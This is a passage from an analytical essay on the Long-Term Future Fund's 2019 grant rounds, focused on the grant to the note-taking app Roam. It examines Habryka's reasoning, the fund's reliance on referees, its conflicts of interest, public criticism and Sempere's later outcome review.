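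Roam looks like a similar case. It was the only software company among the grantees in either of its rounds, and Habryka had already argued in April that better online platforms for intellectual work were a promising area. But the fund didn't publish a list of rejected applicants, so Roam may have had competitors. If Habryka held Roam to his usual standard, he could have supported the grant while thinking the product fell well short of an ideal tool for researchers.

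Habryka didn't rate Roam separately, but he estimated very roughly that the August round was 25% less cost-effective than April's. He still thought both rounds were a much better use of money than the usual alternatives, such as donating to the largest organisations in the field.

Habryka also considered how much difference extra money would make. In April, he praised MIRI as one of the most competent teams working on the long-term future, but recommended only $50,000 because its funding was already solid. He felt conflicted about this because he suspected that a project's value depends mostly on things that rarely change, such as its core staff and the problem it works on. If so, the best projects might deserve much more money than funders usually give them. He had less reason to feel conflicted about Roam, because he expected investors to take over funding it.

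### Relying on other people's judgement

Habryka often deferred to people he trusted, sometimes against his own opinion. In April he recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a PhD student working on impact measures, which are ways to limit how much an AI system changes its surroundings. Habryka thought this research was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems. But he admired how Turner had taught himself the mathematics and sought feedback early, and several researchers he trusted were excited about the work itself. Without their endorsement, he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant, or at least not one that large.

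He relied on referees again in the November round. Habryka recommended $10,000 for Joe Collman, who wanted to study AI safety, mostly because of referrals and testimonials. John Wentworth, who received $30,000 to develop a mathematical theory of abstraction, had strong testimonials from several AI alignment researchers. Wentworth had also posted his ideas on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, where leading researchers responded to them. Habryka called this one of the main reasons for the grant. The exchanges were public, so anyone could judge them.

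The closest match to Roam in that round was Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi, the therapist whose clients had sent testimonials without his filtering them. In both cases the praise came from users, who are well placed to say whether a service helps them but less able to judge whether a young company will survive. Outsiders could try Roam, just as they could read Wentworth's posts, but they could not check how many researchers were using it or what those researchers had told the fund.

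In the same round, the fund supported AI Safety Camp for a third time. Before that grant, Habryka contacted more of the camp's past participants himself, and their responses were mostly positive. He didn't mention doing anything similar for Roam.

### Less checking for small grants

Lummis applied again in April 2019, this time for money to study AI techniques before starting a PhD. This was probably the grant Habryka felt least confident about among those he recommended that round. He didn't know Lummis well and hadn't had time to look closely at the positive reviews he had received. He accepted less checking than usual because the grant was only $10,000, the smallest of the round, and seemed unlikely to have large negative consequences.

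Both reasons apply to Roam's first grant, which was also for $10,000. If Roam had failed, the fund would have lost a small sum and some researchers would have had to move their notes. But Zhu wrote up that grant, and he knew White-Sullivan well, so the fund may have known more about Roam than about Lummis. Habryka didn't say how much checking he did before doubling the amount in November.

He was much more cautious when he thought a project could do harm, but he had little reason to worry about that with a note-taking app. The EA Hotel, by contrast, offered cheap accommodation in Blackpool, England, to people working on EA projects. In feedback he published in the April comments, Habryka worried that it would attract young, dedicated people looking for guidance, and that someone seeking influence could exploit them. He thought the hotel was more likely to be harmful overall than most of the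 projects he had recommended, although he still leaned towards funding it in a later round.

### Publishing the real reasons

Habryka thought funders in the EA movement usually gave too little feedback. In his April writeups, he tried to give the "real reasons" for each grant, his biggest hesitations, and the background beliefs that would help readers predict his future decisions. He acknowledged that other arguments for some grants were easier to defend publicly, but he preferred to explain what had actually persuaded him, even when this was harder to follow.

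This openness let people correct him. Habryka had criticised the EA Hotel for being too eager to seek newspaper publicity. Its founder replied that reporters had approached the hotel uninvited, that one had arrived at the door with a photographer, and that he had since turned down about 20 media requests. Habryka added a note saying he now thought his criticism was mostly false.

The Roam writeup gave readers much less to correct. Habryka listed no concerns about the product and didn't say what would have changed his mind. The whole November report was short because the managers had been busy with internal restructuring, discussions about the fund's scope and fundraising. When Habryka posted it to the EA Forum on 5 January 2020, he planned to follow up with more detailed explanations within a few weeks. He wrote in the comments that he hoped to have time in February.

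He probably never published them. The forum lists later posts that link to the November report, and none is a follow-up. His exchange with Ozzie Gooen about venture capital comes closest to a fuller explanation of the Roam grant, but it mostly concerns why the funding ended.

### Zhu's friendship with White-Sullivan

Personal ties were common in these rounds. Zhu wrote up four grants in August and disclosed a personal connection in three of them. Besides his friendship with White-Sullivan, he had been friends with Alexander Siegenfeld since they were undergraduates, and Stag Lynn was living with him when the fund made Lynn's grant. These three grants totaled $53,000 of the $83,000 Zhu wrote up.

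In a similar case in April, Habryka was the main person recommending a $20,000 grant to Connor Flexman, an independent researcher who lived in the same group house. He wrote that living together complicated his recommendation, and that he hadn't personally seen "concrete, externally verifiable evidence" of Flexman's judgement and competence. He still recommended the grant, partly because John Salvatier, a researcher he respected, had asked for money to hire Flexman.

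When a manager had such a tie, the others decided whether that manager should withdraw from the vote. In the comments on the August grants, Habryka wrote that colleagues could also flag a suspected conflict, and that the others had so far always agreed with the manager's own assessment.

The managers had no precise definition of a conflict of interest, though Habryka thought they had been quite conservative about flagging conflicts. CEA was drafting a formal policy that would be stricter about managers recommending grants to their own organisations but would not cover most other kinds of conflict.

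Habryka's main reassurance was that any manager could veto any grant. He was confident that the fund would not make a grant if a manager thought a colleague had a strong conflict of interest and there was no independent evidence for the grant. The veto offers some protection, but only if the other managers know enough about an application to object. Managers with other jobs may not look closely at a $10,000 grant that a colleague strongly supports.

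He said the fund had disclosed a manager's conflict of interest in the published writeup if that manager's vote had mattered to the decision. The August writeup mentions Zhu's friendship with White-Sullivan, which suggests that Zhu voted on the Roam grant and that his vote mattered. It isn't public how the other managers voted or whether any of them looked into Roam independently.

Even less is known about the November vote. Zhu was still on the fund, and Habryka doesn't mention the friendship in his writeup. Perhaps Zhu withdrew or his vote made no difference, but Habryka may also have left the friendship out because the November writeups were so short.

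Funding people the managers know can also have advantages. A stranger reading one application couldn't have known how much Roam had improved over the previous year, and Zhu's early scepticism is some evidence that he didn't recommend it simply as a favour. Still, a founder with an equally good product and no friend at the fund would have found it harder to get a year of the fund's attention.

### What critics said about the 2019 rounds

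The Long-Term Future Fund's page for April directed readers to the EA Forum, where Habryka answered questions about the grants. Some commenters there said managers shouldn't make grants to their friends. Others questioned particular projects, such as printing copies of a novel that no professional had edited.

Several readers thought the criticism had become too harsh. One found Habryka's writeups more informative than a typical report from GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for detailed research, and worried that rude comments would discourage him from writing more. Habryka wanted people to feel free to share their immediate reactions, since good criticism can be hard to turn into a concrete proposal. He asked them only to describe what they had observed and how they felt about it before passing judgement. He later said he was quite happy with how people had received the report.

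In August, one commenter noted that most of the independent AI safety researchers the fund had supported that year had little or no online presence. The commenter would have been more excited to fund people who wrote publicly, and named Wentworth as one of five examples. Habryka shared that preference but said few such people had applied. Wentworth's grant in the next round supports this answer. But another of the five said they had no references to offer because they knew few people in the field. Relying on trusted referees puts such applicants at a disadvantage, however good their work is.

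Someone else said that Habryka's description of the conflict-of-interest procedure was among the most helpful things for deciding how much to trust the fund, and that it should have been in the report. Habryka had left it out because the procedure was so informal that emphasising it felt strange.

Commenters on the August round don't seem to have disputed the Roam grant, though they argued at length about rationality workshops and a scheme to reform scientific journals.

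In December 2020, when Habryka and the other managers took questions from the public, Jonas Vollmer, by then head of EA Funds, wrote that he thought some of the April 2019 grants weren't good and that some of the critics had been right. He also recalled one case in which the fund may not have handled a conflict of interest well. He didn't say which grants he meant, to avoid harming the recipients. He added that in some other cases donors had seen a conflict where there was none, or the managers had dealt with it properly.

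### Sempere's review of earlier grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere tried to find out how the fund's earlier grants had turned out. He covered the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds because those grantees had had at least two years to produce something. His review therefore doesn't include Roam, but it tests the approach Habryka and his colleagues were using shortly before they funded it.

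Sempere searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, but didn't contact most of them. He rated 23 grants and left out five more, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Gooen, who had suggested the project, was a grantee in the April round.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
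| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which disappointed him at first, but he thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. If the six grants he knew little about all succeeded, the share that met expectations would rise from 48% to 74%. He followed up on some of the grantees who had left little trace online and learned that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

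The ratings also depend on how Sempere judged expectations. One of the grants he rated as more successful than expected was $39,000 for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles's average views per video had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000, but Sempere acknowledged that the real test was whether the videos produced researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly, which he couldn't measure. Roam would present the same problem, because counting users is much easier than finding out whether their research improved.

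Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for tended to do much better. This is mildly encouraging for Roam, since White-Sullivan had a working product when he applied. Sempere also found the reasoning behind some of the grants opaque, even though Habryka had written about many of them at length. The November 2019 writeups would have given him much less information.

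### Habryka's later views on the fund

By December 2020, Habryka had become less involved with the fund, partly because he saw growing pressure to make safer grants. He thought this pressure had greatly reduced the fund's expected value, and he described Zhu's departure as a great loss in this respect. In a later reply, he said he was more excited about the fund than he had been for a long time. He had also written a long internal "rant" about the fund, but gave up on making it publishable because the fund kept changing.

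Habryka was doubtful about evaluating small grants formally. The managers hadn't made forecasts that they could later compare with the results. He had tried making such forecasts at LessWrong, where a useful set usually took him at least five to ten hours, and he thought getting five managers to agree on what to measure would take too long to do for many grants. A colleague said the fund couldn't evaluate every small grant in detail, but might evaluate those that donors had found controversial or that involved a possible conflict of interest. The August grant to Roam would have qualified because of a possible conflict of interest.

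In 2022, Habryka was the main evaluator of the fund's $100,000 grant for a video game about AI safety. Two years later there was no sign of the game, and he said he probably wouldn't make the grant again. But he pointed out that most early software projects produce nothing, and that $100,000 pays a competent engineer's market salary for only two to five months. At that rate, Roam's $30,000 would have bought two and a half to six and a half weeks of work. He also warned donors not to expect analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's from anyone who funds work on the long-term future.

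Habryka's EA Forum account is now deactivated, which makes it unlikely that the longer explanation he planned in January 2020 will ever appear there.
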